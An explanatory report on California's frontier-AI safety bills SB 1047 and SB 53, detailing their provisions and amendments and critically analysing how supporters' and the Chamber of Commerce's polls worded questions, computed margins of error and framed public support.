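# Polls on California's Frontier AI Bills and Whether Public Opinion Mattered

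## The two bills and how to read a poll about them

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill on the safety of "frontier" AI models, the largest and most powerful systems in development. It would have required their developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and made them answerable in court if such harm occurred. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator, exactly a year later.

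Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 both published polls. In an August 2024 survey that the California Chamber of Commerce publicised, 28 per cent of respondents supported the bill and 46 per cent opposed it. In another August survey, from the supporters' side, 65 per cent supported it and 25 per cent opposed it. Neither result means much unless the reader knows what the bill contained when the pollsters asked about it and how much two polls can differ by chance alone.

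### What SB 1047 would have required

Most state laws on AI deal with what the systems produce, such as deepfakes or discriminatory decisions. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, stresses that SB 1047 differed by covering how a model is built. The bill targeted "critical harms": the spread of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, mass-casualty events, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

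Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build in the means to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol, which it would publish with sensitive passages removed. Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or enable a critical harm and put safeguards in place. According to the legislative digest reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), the final text prohibited release where an "unreasonable risk" of such harm remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would check the developer's compliance every year. The developer also had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general and could not punish employees who took concerns to that office. The bill also required companies that rent out large computing clusters to vet customers who might train a frontier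 model on them. The state would plan a public cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and start-ups.

The bill would have applied to few companies. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold for fine-tuning, or training an existing model further to adapt it, was $10 million, so a start-up that spent less than that adapting someone else's model would have had no duties under the bill.

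Enforcement lay mainly with the attorney general, who could sue for damages or ask a court to order a company to stop. Kohler notes that civil penalties, which are fines outside the criminal law, applied only in limited circumstances, such as actual harm to people or property. The bill therefore combined rules about conduct in advance with liability afterwards, and a pollster describing it in one sentence could fairly emphasise either.

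### Who backed the bill and who fought it

In California, a bill co-sponsor is an outside organisation that formally backs a bill and can help to draft or promote it. SB 1047 had three, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a release from Wiener's office: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research organisation concerned with catastrophic risk; Economic Security California Action; and Encode Justice, a youth-led group. A poll sponsor, by contrast, commissions and pays for a survey, though one organisation can be both.

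Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, also supported the bill. Anthropic, a developer that the law would have regulated, gave it measured support after the legislature adopted some of the company's suggested changes. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, along with technology trade associations and a business coalition led by the Chamber of Commerce. They mainly argued that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that the bill would damage open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, prominent Democrats in Congress, also opposed it. Because Democrats were on both sides, party loyalty would have been little help to a voter who first heard of SB 1047 in a poll.

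While the fight was still going on, Senator Scott Wiener's office claimed in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* that public polling had "repeatedly shown overwhelming, bipartisan support", though the release gave no figures.

### The amendments of August 2024

The text of SB 1047 changed in the middle of August, the month in which the two conflicting polls appeared, so the version a poll asked about depends on when it was conducted. According to the bill history kept by LegiPlex, a legislative tracking service, the Assembly amended the text on 3 July and did not amend it again until 19 August. The Assembly's appropriations committee had required the 19 August amendments when it approved the bill by 11 votes to 3 on 15 August. The Assembly made its last changes on 22 August. A poll conducted in early August was therefore about the July version, and one conducted in September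 was about the final version. Between 15 and 19 August, pollsters had to choose which version to describe, because the changes were public but not yet in the printed bill.

The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the amendments were meant to make the bill more palatable to Silicon Valley. Calvin went through them one by one in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and so had an interest in presenting them as reasonable concessions, but Kohler's independent account matches his on the main changes.

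| | Before the amendments | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new state office, the Frontier Model Division | No new division; an existing agency takes over its main tasks under a nine-member board |
| Standard of conduct | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases |
| False statements | Certificates of compliance under penalty of perjury | Statements to the attorney general, with no new criminal liability |
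| Civil penalties | Possible for violations that had harmed nobody | Only for violations that cause harm or an imminent risk to public safety |
| Safety protocol | Sent to the Frontier Model Division | Published with redactions; the attorney general can see the full text |

The amendments also made the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning permanent, so that no agency could lower it later.

Several of the Chamber's objections concerned provisions in the middle column. In a 9 August article, the Chamber attacked the bill for its criminal penalties, its "totally new regulatory body" and its "kill switch". A survey question that mentioned a new regulator was accurate that day but out of date two weeks later. The shutdown requirement, which opponents called the kill switch, stayed in the bill to the end, as did the safety protocol and the yearly audit. A question limited to those core duties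 would have described either version of the bill fairly well.

### From the veto to SB 53

The Senate had passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by an official count of 48 to 16, though Ghaffary (2024) reported 41 to 9 that evening and Wiener's office announced 49 to 15. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes on 29 August by 30 to 9. Newsom then had a month to decide. In his veto message, he accepted the need for safety rules but faulted this bill for lacking an empirical basis.

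He then convened a panel of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Li, who had campaigned against SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state supreme court and president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. It endorsed no particular bill but recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risk and outsiders can check the disclosures.

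Wiener based SB 53 on that report. The bill applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places heavier requirements on those with annual revenues above $500 million. According to the 11 September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), these large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. Smaller frontier developers have to provide only a basic report on each model.

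All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers, and it revives CalCompute. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

SB 53 leaves out most of what had made its predecessor, SB 1047, controversial. It does not specify how safe a model has to be. While the bill awaited Newsom's decision, Senator Scott Wiener's office pointed out in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that it creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), prepared for a hearing on 16 July, noted that SB 53 also lacked SB 1047's requirement that developers keep the ability to shut a model down.

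Legislators also narrowed this bill as it moved through the legislature. In July the committee added yearly outside audits from 2030 and a revenue threshold of $100 million. By September the audits were gone, the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million, and the maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million. Polls on SB 53, like those on SB 1047, therefore need to be compared with the version of the bill that existed when they were conducted.

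Encode and Economic Security California Action returned as co-sponsors of the bill, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Anthropic supported the bill, as did labour and civil society groups. Two technology industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it outright. The Chamber of Commerce softened its 2024 position to "oppose unless amended", which was also the position of TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to revise their positions after the last amendments.

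The legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025, and the governor signed it on 29 September. In the announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), he presented it as a law that protects the public while letting the industry grow.

### How to read the numbers

A pollster first decides whose opinion to measure. Registered voters are people on the electoral roll. Likely voters are the smaller group the pollster expects to vote, based on their voting record or stated plans. Some surveys cover all adults, including people who cannot or do not vote. These groups differ in age, education and income, so two honest polls of "Californians" can produce slightly different results even if they ask the same questions.

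Many pollsters now use online panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to answer surveys, often for a small payment. Panels are quick and cheap, but their members are not a random sample of the population. Pollsters try to correct for this by weighting the answers. Suppose women are half of the electorate but only 400 of 1,000 respondents. Each woman's answer then counts as 1.25 answers and each man's as 0.83, so the two groups count equally. Weighting can correct only for traits that the pollster has measured. If people on the panel are keener on technology than other people of the same age, sex and education, weighting by those three traits will not remove the difference.

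Toplines are the published percentages for the whole sample. A good topline document prints the questions word for word, in the order respondents saw them, with every answer they could choose. Press releases often give only the percentages, which makes it hard to tell what people were agreeing to.

The answer "not sure" matters on a subject this obscure. More people choose it when it appears on the screen, and when respondents have to pick a side, some do so without having thought about the subject before. In the Chamber's poll 26 per cent of respondents took neither side, and in the supporters' poll 10 per cent did. Without those people, the Chamber's 28 to 46 becomes 38 to 62 and the supporters' 65 to 25 becomes 72 to 28. A release that reports support only "among those with an opinion" can make the public look more decided than it is.

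Net support is the percentage in favour minus the percentage against. It was minus 18 in the Chamber's poll and plus 40 in the supporters' poll, a gap of 58 points. Net support is useful for comparing polls, but it doesn't show how many people are undecided, because 45 to 35 and 15 to 5 both give plus 10. It also varies more than a plain percentage, because a person who changes sides lowers one percentage and raises the other.

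The margin of error is the range within which sampling chance alone would move a result in 95 of 100 samples. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p give a certain answer, it is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The margin of error is widest when opinion splits evenly, so pollsters usually quote it for p = 0.5. With 1,000 interviews, that gives 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000), or about ±3.1 percentage points. Subgroups have wider margins because they are smaller. The margin for 250 Republicans within the same sample is about ±6.2 points.

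The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours AI regulation and ran several of the polls on SB 1047, stated a margin of ±5.2 points. Solving the formula for sample size gives (0.98/0.052)², or about 355, so a poll of 1,000 people with that margin is only as precise as a simple random sample of 355. The usual cause is weighting, which makes the result depend heavily on a few people when their answers count several times as much as others. A wide margin does not mean a poll is worse, because a pollster who weights 1,000 panel members heavily and still quotes ±3.1 has left out this loss of precision. For an online panel, any margin also assumes that the weighted panel behaves like a random sample.

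The same arithmetic shows whether chance could have produced the two results of August 2024. For net support the margin is

1.96 × √((a + b − (a − b)²)/n),

where a and b are the shares in favour and against. Suppose, pessimistically, that each poll had the precision of only 355 interviews. The margin on each net figure is then about ±9 points, and the margin on the difference between them about ±12.5. The actual difference was 58. Chance can account for a small part of that at most. The rest has to come from things that no margin of error covers, such as who was on the panel, what respondents heard about the bill before they answered, and how the question described it.

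## The polls that supporters of SB 1047 published

Between May and September 2024, supporters of SB 1047 published at least five polls that they had run or paid for, and every one showed a majority in favour. The first was David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). According to The American Prospect, a political magazine, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety commissioned it.

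AIPI then ran three polls in July and August. In its release for the July poll, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, AIPI wrote that its mission was to "demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns about the future of AI". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, also published the July results, in *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024). AIPI published the early August results in *Poll*, a release subtitled "Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047".

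In September Economic Security Project Action, the national group behind one of the bill's co-sponsors, commissioned the polling firm YouGov to survey voters across the United States. The group's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) lists the questions and answers. In its press release, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), the group also cited a poll of Latino voters by the Latino Community Foundation (2024), a Californian network of philanthropists.

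| Firm | Poll sponsor | Dates in 2024 | Sample and margin of error | Case against the bill in the question? | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | Lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety | 18–22 May | 800 likely voters in California, ±3.5 | No | 77 for |
| AIPI | AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 Californians, ±5.2 | Yes | 59 for, 20 against, 22 not sure |
| AIPI | AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters, ±4.9 | Yes | 65 for, 25 against |
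| AIPI | AIPI | Late August | Californians, ±4.2 | Yes | 70 for |
| YouGov | Economic Security Project Action | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide, ±3.1 | No | 78 for, 12 against, 10 not sure |
| BSP Research | Latino Community Foundation | Released in September | 902 Latino voters in California, ±3.3 | Wording unknown | 75 for |

### What respondents heard about the bill

Binder's interviewers reached likely voters by telephone, email and text message, in English and Spanish. In the published question, they described a proposal without giving the bill's number. It would require companies developing the most powerful AI systems to test them for safety risks before release. If the tests showed that a system could cause a catastrophe, such as by bringing down the banks, cutting off electricity or helping to make biological weapons, its developer would have to add reasonable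 safeguards. A company that failed to test its systems or add the safeguards could be held accountable by the state attorney general.

The question summarised the bill's core duties accurately, except that it limited them to "California companies", whereas the bill would have covered any developer doing business in the state. The larger problem is that respondents heard nothing about what the rules might cost or why anyone objected. They were in effect deciding whether a company should act if it finds that its product could help someone build a biological weapon, and few people would say no. Of the whole sample of likely voters, 77 per cent supported the proposal and 55 per cent supported it strongly. Support was 82 per cent among Democrats and 73 per cent among both Republicans and independents.

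The interviewers then gave the same people more information, and support rose to 82 per cent. David Binder Research said this information covered the "core provisions" of the legislation but did not print it in the memo. Since the same 800 people answered both times, some of them probably responded to what they heard. But the 82 per cent does not show how voters would judge the bill after following the debate, where they would also hear the opponents' case.

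The memo's summary also overstated its figures. The firm wrote that "the vast majority" of voters considered action by California a very high priority, but 86 per cent called AI safety rules an important priority and 61 per cent called them a very important one. The figures on trust were clearer, with 66 per cent saying they did not trust technology companies to pay enough attention to safety and 25 per cent saying they did.

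AIPI gave respondents more detail, including arguments from both sides. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) prints the July questions. Respondents first read that SB 1047 would require safety tests and make developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions. They then read the supporters' argument that future models might help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Finally, they read the opponents' argument that the bill would damage innovation, create needless red tape and push companies out of California, and that small and open-source developers would suffer most. Respondents could answer "support", "oppose" or "not sure".

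AIPI's question was a much better test than Binder's, though it wasn't neutral. The opponents' paragraph made more separate points than the supporters', but one was that supporters were "fear mongering", which criticizes the supporters without giving voters a reason to oppose the bill. The paragraph also left out the industry's main argument, that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told The American Prospect that the question "at least attempts to present balanced arguments", but acknowledged that people could disagree about which arguments to use. Critics objected to AIPI's choice of arguments, and in September AIPI wrote a new set of questions with one of those critics, Dean Ball.

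In AIPI's July poll, which included the case against the bill, 59 per cent supported it, 18 points fewer than in Binder's poll. The opponents' arguments may have lowered support, but the polls also differed in other ways. AIPI drew its respondents from online panels, while Binder used the voter file. AIPI also described the bill differently and asked about it seven weeks later. It is impossible to tell from these two polls how much each difference contributed to the gap.

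### The same description in two electorates

YouGov, polling for Economic Security Project Action, added an introduction telling respondents that the California legislature had recently passed a bill to regulate AI and that it could have "national impacts" because so many AI companies are in the state. The description of the bill that followed was almost word for word the one Binder had used. The results were almost the same too. Nationally, 78 per cent supported the bill and 54 per cent supported it strongly, compared with 77 and 55 per cent in California in May.

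The May poll sampled Californians whom Binder expected to vote, while the September poll sampled registered voters across the country, most of whom had no stake in California politics. Between the two polls, the legislature rewrote parts of the bill, Silicon Valley campaigned against it, and Nancy Pelosi publicly opposed it. If the Californians had been drawing on some knowledge of SB 1047, their answers would probably have differed at least a little from those of the national sample. The matching results suggest that respondents in both polls were mostly judging the few sentences the pollsters gave them.

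Respondents in both polls may really want companies to test dangerous products before selling them, and the question may have measured that wish quite well. The match between the two polls doesn't prove that the wording raised support, because neither pollster tried another wording on the same population. It also doesn't show that Californians' views of SB 1047 stayed the same from May to September, because only one of the polls was about Californians.

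The difference in party balance between California and the country would have had little effect on the match. In Binder's poll, support was only 9 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, so if a tenth of voters were Republicans instead of Democrats, overall support would fall by about one point.

### How 78 per cent became 80

Economic Security Project Action's headline instead used the "80%" from a second question, in which YouGov told respondents that the bill was on its way to Governor Newsom and asked whether he should sign or reject it. Eighty per cent chose "sign it" and the other 20 per cent chose "reject it", the only two options published.

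A moment earlier, 78 per cent of the same respondents had supported the bill, 12 per cent had opposed it and 10 per cent had been unsure. Now 80 per cent chose signing and 20 per cent chose rejection, so net support fell from plus 66 to plus 60 even though the share in favour rose. If everyone who had expressed a view stuck to it, about a fifth of the unsure respondents chose signing and the rest chose rejection. Rejecting may feel like the safer choice to somebody who knows nothing about a bill.

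AIPI had asked nearly the same question in July, with "not sure" as a third answer. In the Future of Life Institute results, 52 per cent wanted Newsom to sign, 14 per cent wanted a veto and 34 per cent were not sure. Excluding those who were not sure, the split is 79 to 21, almost the same as YouGov's 80 to 20, though this is partly luck because the two samples heard different descriptions. Support of 80 per cent and support of 52 per cent give quite different impressions of public opinion, and much of the difference comes from whether respondents could answer "not sure".

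A journalist who cited the YouGov figure after the veto wrote of 80 per cent of "Americans", but the figure was for registered voters.

### Two polls from outside the campaign

The 75 per cent figure from the Latino Community Foundation's poll appears only in the bill co-sponsor's release, which cites question 34 of the survey. It looks like stronger evidence because it might come from an organisation with no part in the fight over the bill. The foundation hired BSP Research, a Latino-owned firm led by political scientists, and two charitable funds paid for the work. Latino Community Foundation's *New Poll Shows Economic Issues as Top Concern for California Latino Voters* (2024), the longer version of its announcement, says a good deal about AI but does not mention SB 1047. It reports that eight in ten respondents would be more likely to vote for a candidate who favoured regulating AI to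 make it "safe, secure, and trustworthy".

The foundation favoured AI regulation in general. In Governing's *What Do California Latinos Think About AI?*, a republished Sacramento Bee report, the foundation's chief executive, Julián Castro, called for "smart regulation, good regulation" and for lawmakers to consult Latino communities. He did not take a side on SB 1047 there or in the foundation's announcements. Campaigners chose which of the poll's results to publicise, and without the wording of question 34, it is impossible to tell whether the 75 per cent figure came from a one-sided question like Binder's or a two-sided one like AIPI's. The poll also covered only Latino voters, so its results do not represent the state as a whole.

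In a second outside poll, researchers at three Californian universities interviewed 1,685 likely voters across the state from 12 to 25 September. They found that 56.9 per cent supported the bill and 14.7 per cent opposed it, with a margin of error of ±2.4 points. The results appeared in USC's *State poll* (2024) on 30 September, the day after the veto, so they could not have affected Newsom's decision. The release describes the bill as requiring developers of advanced AI to adopt safety measures but does not print the question.

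This result is the best sign that the majority support did not depend only on who paid for the polls. Support was well below the 77 to 80 per cent that the bill's co-sponsors advertised, and 28 per cent of likely voters took neither side. But opposition was lower than in AIPI's July poll, and about 79 per cent of those who took a side supported the bill.

### Whether support rose over the summer

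AIPI's three results, 59, 65 and 70 per cent, look like a steady climb, and supporters of the bill described them as one. Each figure has its own margin of error, so the margin on a change between two polls is wider than on either alone. It is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. From July to early August that gives

√(5.2² + 4.9²) ≈ 7.1 points.

Sampling chance alone could have produced the 6-point rise from 59 to 65 per cent. It could also have produced the next rise, from 65 to 70 per cent, which was 5 points with a combined margin of error of about 6.5. Over the whole period, support rose 11 points, from 59 to 70 per cent, with a margin of about 6.7, which is more than chance would normally produce. Support in AIPI's polls therefore probably rose between 9 July and the end of August.

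Opposition rose along with support, from 20 per cent in July to 25 per cent in early August, so net support hardly moved, from plus 39 to plus 40. Among respondents who took a side, the share in favour fell slightly, from 75 per cent to 72. The largest change was in the share of the sample who took neither side, which fell from 22 per cent to 10. That drop of 12 points is very unlikely to be chance, because the margin on the change is roughly 5 points, using the effective sample sizes of about 355 and 400 implied by AIPI's margins.

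The same thing happened to the questions about single provisions. Support for each of the four that AIPI reported in early August, including emergency shutdown and cybersecurity rules, was 9 or 10 points higher than in July. Growing news coverage, a different mix of panel members, or a change in how the survey presented the "not sure" option could have made people readier to answer every question. Support for the bill as a whole rose by 6 points and opposition rose by 5, so the change doesn't look like a shift of opinion towards the bill.

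By late August the amendments had also changed the bill that respondents were judging. Based on the text that The American Prospect printed, AIPI's question still opened with the same sentence about safety tests and liability as in July. Someone who knew the bill only from the survey would not have learned that it had been amended. The 70 per cent result therefore cannot show that voters liked the amended bill better.

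Support was lower in two mid-September polls. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports 62 per cent in favour in the joint poll, and the university poll found 57 per cent. Both polls used different questions from the earlier ones, so they do not prove that support fell, just as the earlier figures do not prove that it surged.

### The claim of six balanced polls

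A stronger description of the polls appeared after the veto, in a Guardian article of 16 October by Garrison Lovely, the journalist who had covered them for the American Prospect in August. In *Californians Want Controls on AI*, Lovely (2024) wrote that six statewide polls "that presented pro and con arguments for the bill" had shown strong majorities in support, and that support had risen over time. He did not name the six polls in the text.

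AIPI's three polls and the joint poll fit the description, which makes four. Reaching six would require two more from Binder's poll, the Latino Community Foundation's and the universities'. Binder's published question has no argument against the bill, so the other two would both need to have presented arguments from each side. Their published summaries do not show that they did.

Lovely added that groups sympathetic to SB 1047 had commissioned or conducted all the surveys he had mentioned. That is clearly true of AIPI and Binder, but not of the university researchers, and only loosely true of the Latino Community Foundation. If he counted those last two polls, he understated how independent his evidence was. Otherwise, he seems to have counted Binder's poll as balanced or to have meant polls that few others cited. He could have made a safer but still strong claim by writing that four statewide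 polls with arguments from both sides, all involving AIPI, showed majorities of 59 to 70 per cent.

### What respondents thought of the parts

In July and again in early August, AIPI asked about the bill's provisions one at a time. These questions included no arguments, although respondents had read both sides' arguments at the start. The July figures come from the Future of Life Institute survey sheet and the August ones from AIPI, whose release gave exact figures for four provisions.

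| Provision | July: for | July: against | July: not sure | Early August: for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety measures against hazardous capabilities | 74 | 5 | 20 | 83 |
| Cybersecurity, testing, safety protocols and risk management | 73 | 9 | 18 | 83 |
| Emergency shutdown | 73 | 6 | 20 | 82 |
| Liability for catastrophic harm | 70 | 9 | 20 | 80 |
| Testing large models for the ability to cause catastrophe | 67 | 11 | 22 | – |
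| Cloud companies must track who builds AI models | 59 | 11 | 31 | – |
| Public computing platform | 54 | 11 | 35 | – |
| Frontier Model Division | 53 | 13 | 34 | – |

Opposition to the bill's individual provisions was low, ranging from 5 to 13 per cent. The more popular provisions differed from the less popular ones mainly in how many respondents were unsure. About a fifth were unsure when a provision's name stated its benefit, as "safety measures" does, and about a third were unsure when the question named an institution, such as the Frontier Model Division, or an administrative duty.

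AIPI misreported two results in its July release. It said that 73 per cent of respondents, including 70 per cent of those who work in technology, wanted companies to test large models for the ability to cause catastrophe. The detailed tables give 67 and 60 per cent, and the higher figures are for emergency shutdown. AIPI also reported technology workers' support for liability as 60 per cent, but the tables give 73. The second error made the bill look less popular, so the mistakes are more likely to come from carelessness than slant.

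In early August AIPI also asked about changes that Anthropic wanted. A majority preferred the existing text every time:

- 55 per cent thought the bill good policy as it stood, and 23 per cent wanted it less strict.
- 69 per cent wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, and 17 per cent wanted companies to be liable only after a catastrophe.
- 69 per cent wanted broad protection for whistleblowers, including contractors, and 17 per cent wanted narrower protection.
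- 56 per cent wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division, and 16 per cent wanted to remove it.
- 51 per cent thought companies should not be able to redact their published safety protocols, and 25 per cent thought they should.

Daniel Colson, AIPI's executive director, called this an "undeniable public mandate" for the version that technology companies had not yet changed. But the poll's choices were less balanced than his claim suggests. Respondents who read only about liability after a catastrophe were rejecting a weaker proposal than Anthropic's, which would have limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. In its release, AIPI also presented Anthropic as lobbying against the bill, though the company had offered to support it if legislators made the changes it requested.

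Ten days after the poll, legislators announced amendments that removed the Division, limited the penalties much as Anthropic had asked and allowed redactions. Support for the bill stood at 70 per cent in AIPI's next poll. It should have dropped if respondents had held firm views on these points and noticed the changes, but most had probably not noticed, and the opening sentence of the question did not make the changes clear. Legislators could reasonably conclude that voters wanted safety rules, but had much less reason to think that voters would mind losing any one of these provisions.

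### What "just right" can mean

Near the end of the July survey, AIPI asked whether SB 1047 was too aggressive in regulating AI, just right or not aggressive enough. Sixty per cent chose "just right", 14 per cent "too aggressive" and 25 per cent "not aggressive enough". The Future of Life Institute sheet shows no "not sure" option for this question.

To call a law "just right", a person needs some idea of what a stricter or looser law would look like. Respondents had read a short description, two sets of arguments and eight provisions, most of them probably for the first time. They had not read about other possible laws, how many companies the bill would cover or what existing law already required. "Just right" was also the middle answer, a natural choice for people without a view.

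Only 47 per cent of respondents wanted their representatives in the legislature to vote for the bill, and 38 per cent were not sure. A few questions later, 60 per cent called the bill "just right", so at least 13 of those 60 points came from people who had not said they wanted the legislature to pass it. In total, 85 per cent called the bill either just right or not aggressive enough, although only 59 per cent had supported it at the start of the survey.

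When people with no prior opinion make up an answer on the spot, pollsters call it a non-attitude. Some of the 60 per cent had surely thought about AI and meant what they said, but for the rest, "just right" probably meant that nothing in the survey had sounded alarming. Non-attitudes would also help explain why 59 per cent supported the bill but only 47 per cent wanted their representatives to vote for it. Opposition fell too, from 20 to 15 per cent, as respondents on both sides moved to "not sure" when asked what the legislature should do rather than whether they liked a description.

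## The Chamber of Commerce poll and the poll written with an opponent

Unlike any of the supporters' polls, the Chamber poll found more Californians against SB 1047 than for it, by 46 per cent to 28, with 26 per cent neutral. Strong opponents outnumbered strong supporters by 21 per cent to 11. Bold Decision, a polling firm, interviewed 1,005 likely voters in the November election online from 9 to 12 August 2024.

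Adam Rosenblatt, a partner at the firm, reported the results in a three-page memo, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). He printed five questions in full as "key highlights", so the survey may have included others. He did not say who paid for it, though a representative of the Chamber answered when a journalist asked about the wording. The margin of error he gave, ±3.09 points, does not account for weighting.

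### What respondents read before they reached the bill

The interview began with two general questions about AI. Forty-two per cent of respondents had recently heard a lot about it and 45 per cent had heard some, but none of the published questions covered whether they had heard of SB 1047. A third viewed AI positively, 26 per cent viewed it negatively and 37 per cent were neutral.

Respondents were next asked how important it was for California to lead the AI industry. They first read three sentences in AI's favour, which said that the state had long led the world in technology, that many people expected AI to benefit consumers, and that experts thought AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. Rosenblatt did not name the experts. California has about 39 million residents, so 11 million new jobs would be more than one for every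 four of them. Eighty per cent of respondents called leadership in AI very or somewhat important.

An earlier question can prime respondents by bringing an idea to mind, so that they give it more weight in their next answer. The question about SB 1047 came straight after the one about jobs and ended with a warning that companies might leave, "taking investment and jobs away from California". Respondents had just read that these could amount to $400 billion in investment and 11 million jobs. Most had also just said that California's lead mattered to them, which made opposing the bill the consistent answer. Bold Decision also asked them to answer "given everything you just read".

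How many points this added to the opposition is unknown. To measure this, Bold Decision would have had to ask a random half of the sample about the bill without mentioning the jobs first, and Rosenblatt reported no such comparison.

### The description of the bill, clause by clause

When the interviews took place, the current version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) was the one the Assembly had amended on 3 July.

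Bold Decision first told respondents that the law would create a new state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". The July text would have created a Frontier Model Division within an existing agency, overseen by a five-member board. Calling the Division a new agency was imprecise but not badly wrong.

The description of the Division's job was much less accurate. The Division would have reviewed companies' yearly certificates of compliance, advised the attorney general and issued guidance on safety and audits. Developers had to "consider" that guidance, but their duties came from the statute, and each company wrote its own safety protocol. The Division could not license a model or approve its design. Its main power to make binding rules was to set, from 2027, how much computing power brought a model under the law.

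Respondents then read that "small startup companies" might have to pay fines. Until 2027 the bill would have covered only developers who trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, or who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. At $100 million per 10^26 operations, that much fine-tuning would cost $30 million. A heavily funded start-up might spend these amounts, but few people would call it small. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary published two days before the veto, lists the range of developers covered among the points opponents had misrepresented.

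Opponents had one good reason to worry about smaller companies. The $100 million minimum applied only to training a model from scratch. From 2027 the Division could have changed the threshold for fine-tuning, and the July text set no minimum cost for the new threshold. Bold Decision could fairly have said that the law might later reach smaller companies that adapt large models, but it presented small start-ups as the law's targets.

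The figure of "tens of millions of dollars" in fines was about right for large developers. For a first violation, a court could impose a civil penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for any later one, up to 30 per cent. For a model that cost $100 million, the maximum would be $10 million and then $30 million. But a company that had trained its own model could owe that much only if it had already spent more than $100 million on computing, so a small company could hardly have faced a fine of this size.

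Bold Decision said companies would owe these fines if they failed to carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". Under the July text, a developer that broke the statute would have owed a penalty after the attorney general sued and won in court. The Division could advise the attorney general but could not fine anyone.

The Chamber poll's final claim, introduced with "some say", was that regulation like SB 1047 might drive companies out of the state or the country. Opponents were making this argument, and AIPI had included it in its July question alongside the supporters' case. The Chamber poll gave respondents no reply to it. One reply was that moving would not have helped a company, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in California. Several researchers at leading AI companies told The American Prospect that they did not believe companies would leave, and one called the idea "complete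 nonsense".

The most serious fault in Bold Decision's poll was that it never told respondents what the bill was for. It didn't mention safety tests, weapons, cyberattacks or catastrophic harm, so someone who knew SB 1047 only from this survey would have thought it was a scheme to let officials fine start-ups, and could reasonably have opposed it.

In his summary, Rosenblatt attributed the survey's arguments to the voters. He wrote that likely voters "express great concern" that laws such as SB 1047 would hold back innovation and damage jobs and the economy. None of the five questions he printed asked whether voters had these concerns. The last question asked whether the federal government or the states should set policy on safe AI, and 51 per cent chose the federal government and 25 per cent the states.

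### How the result got ahead of the wording

The figures came out about two weeks after the interviews, just before the legislature's final votes at the end of August. The Chamber got them into Politico's California newsletter but did not at first publish the full results. Garrison Lovely obtained the question and printed it in The American Prospect, and the full results appeared later the same day. Until then, the newsletter's readers knew that 46 per cent opposed the bill but couldn't see what those people had read about it. Politico did mention that other polls had produced very different results.

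The part about a new agency was also out of date by then, because legislators had dropped the Frontier Model Division days after the last interview. The trade press had reported the change, for example in Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), so the Chamber could have mentioned it when promoting the result.

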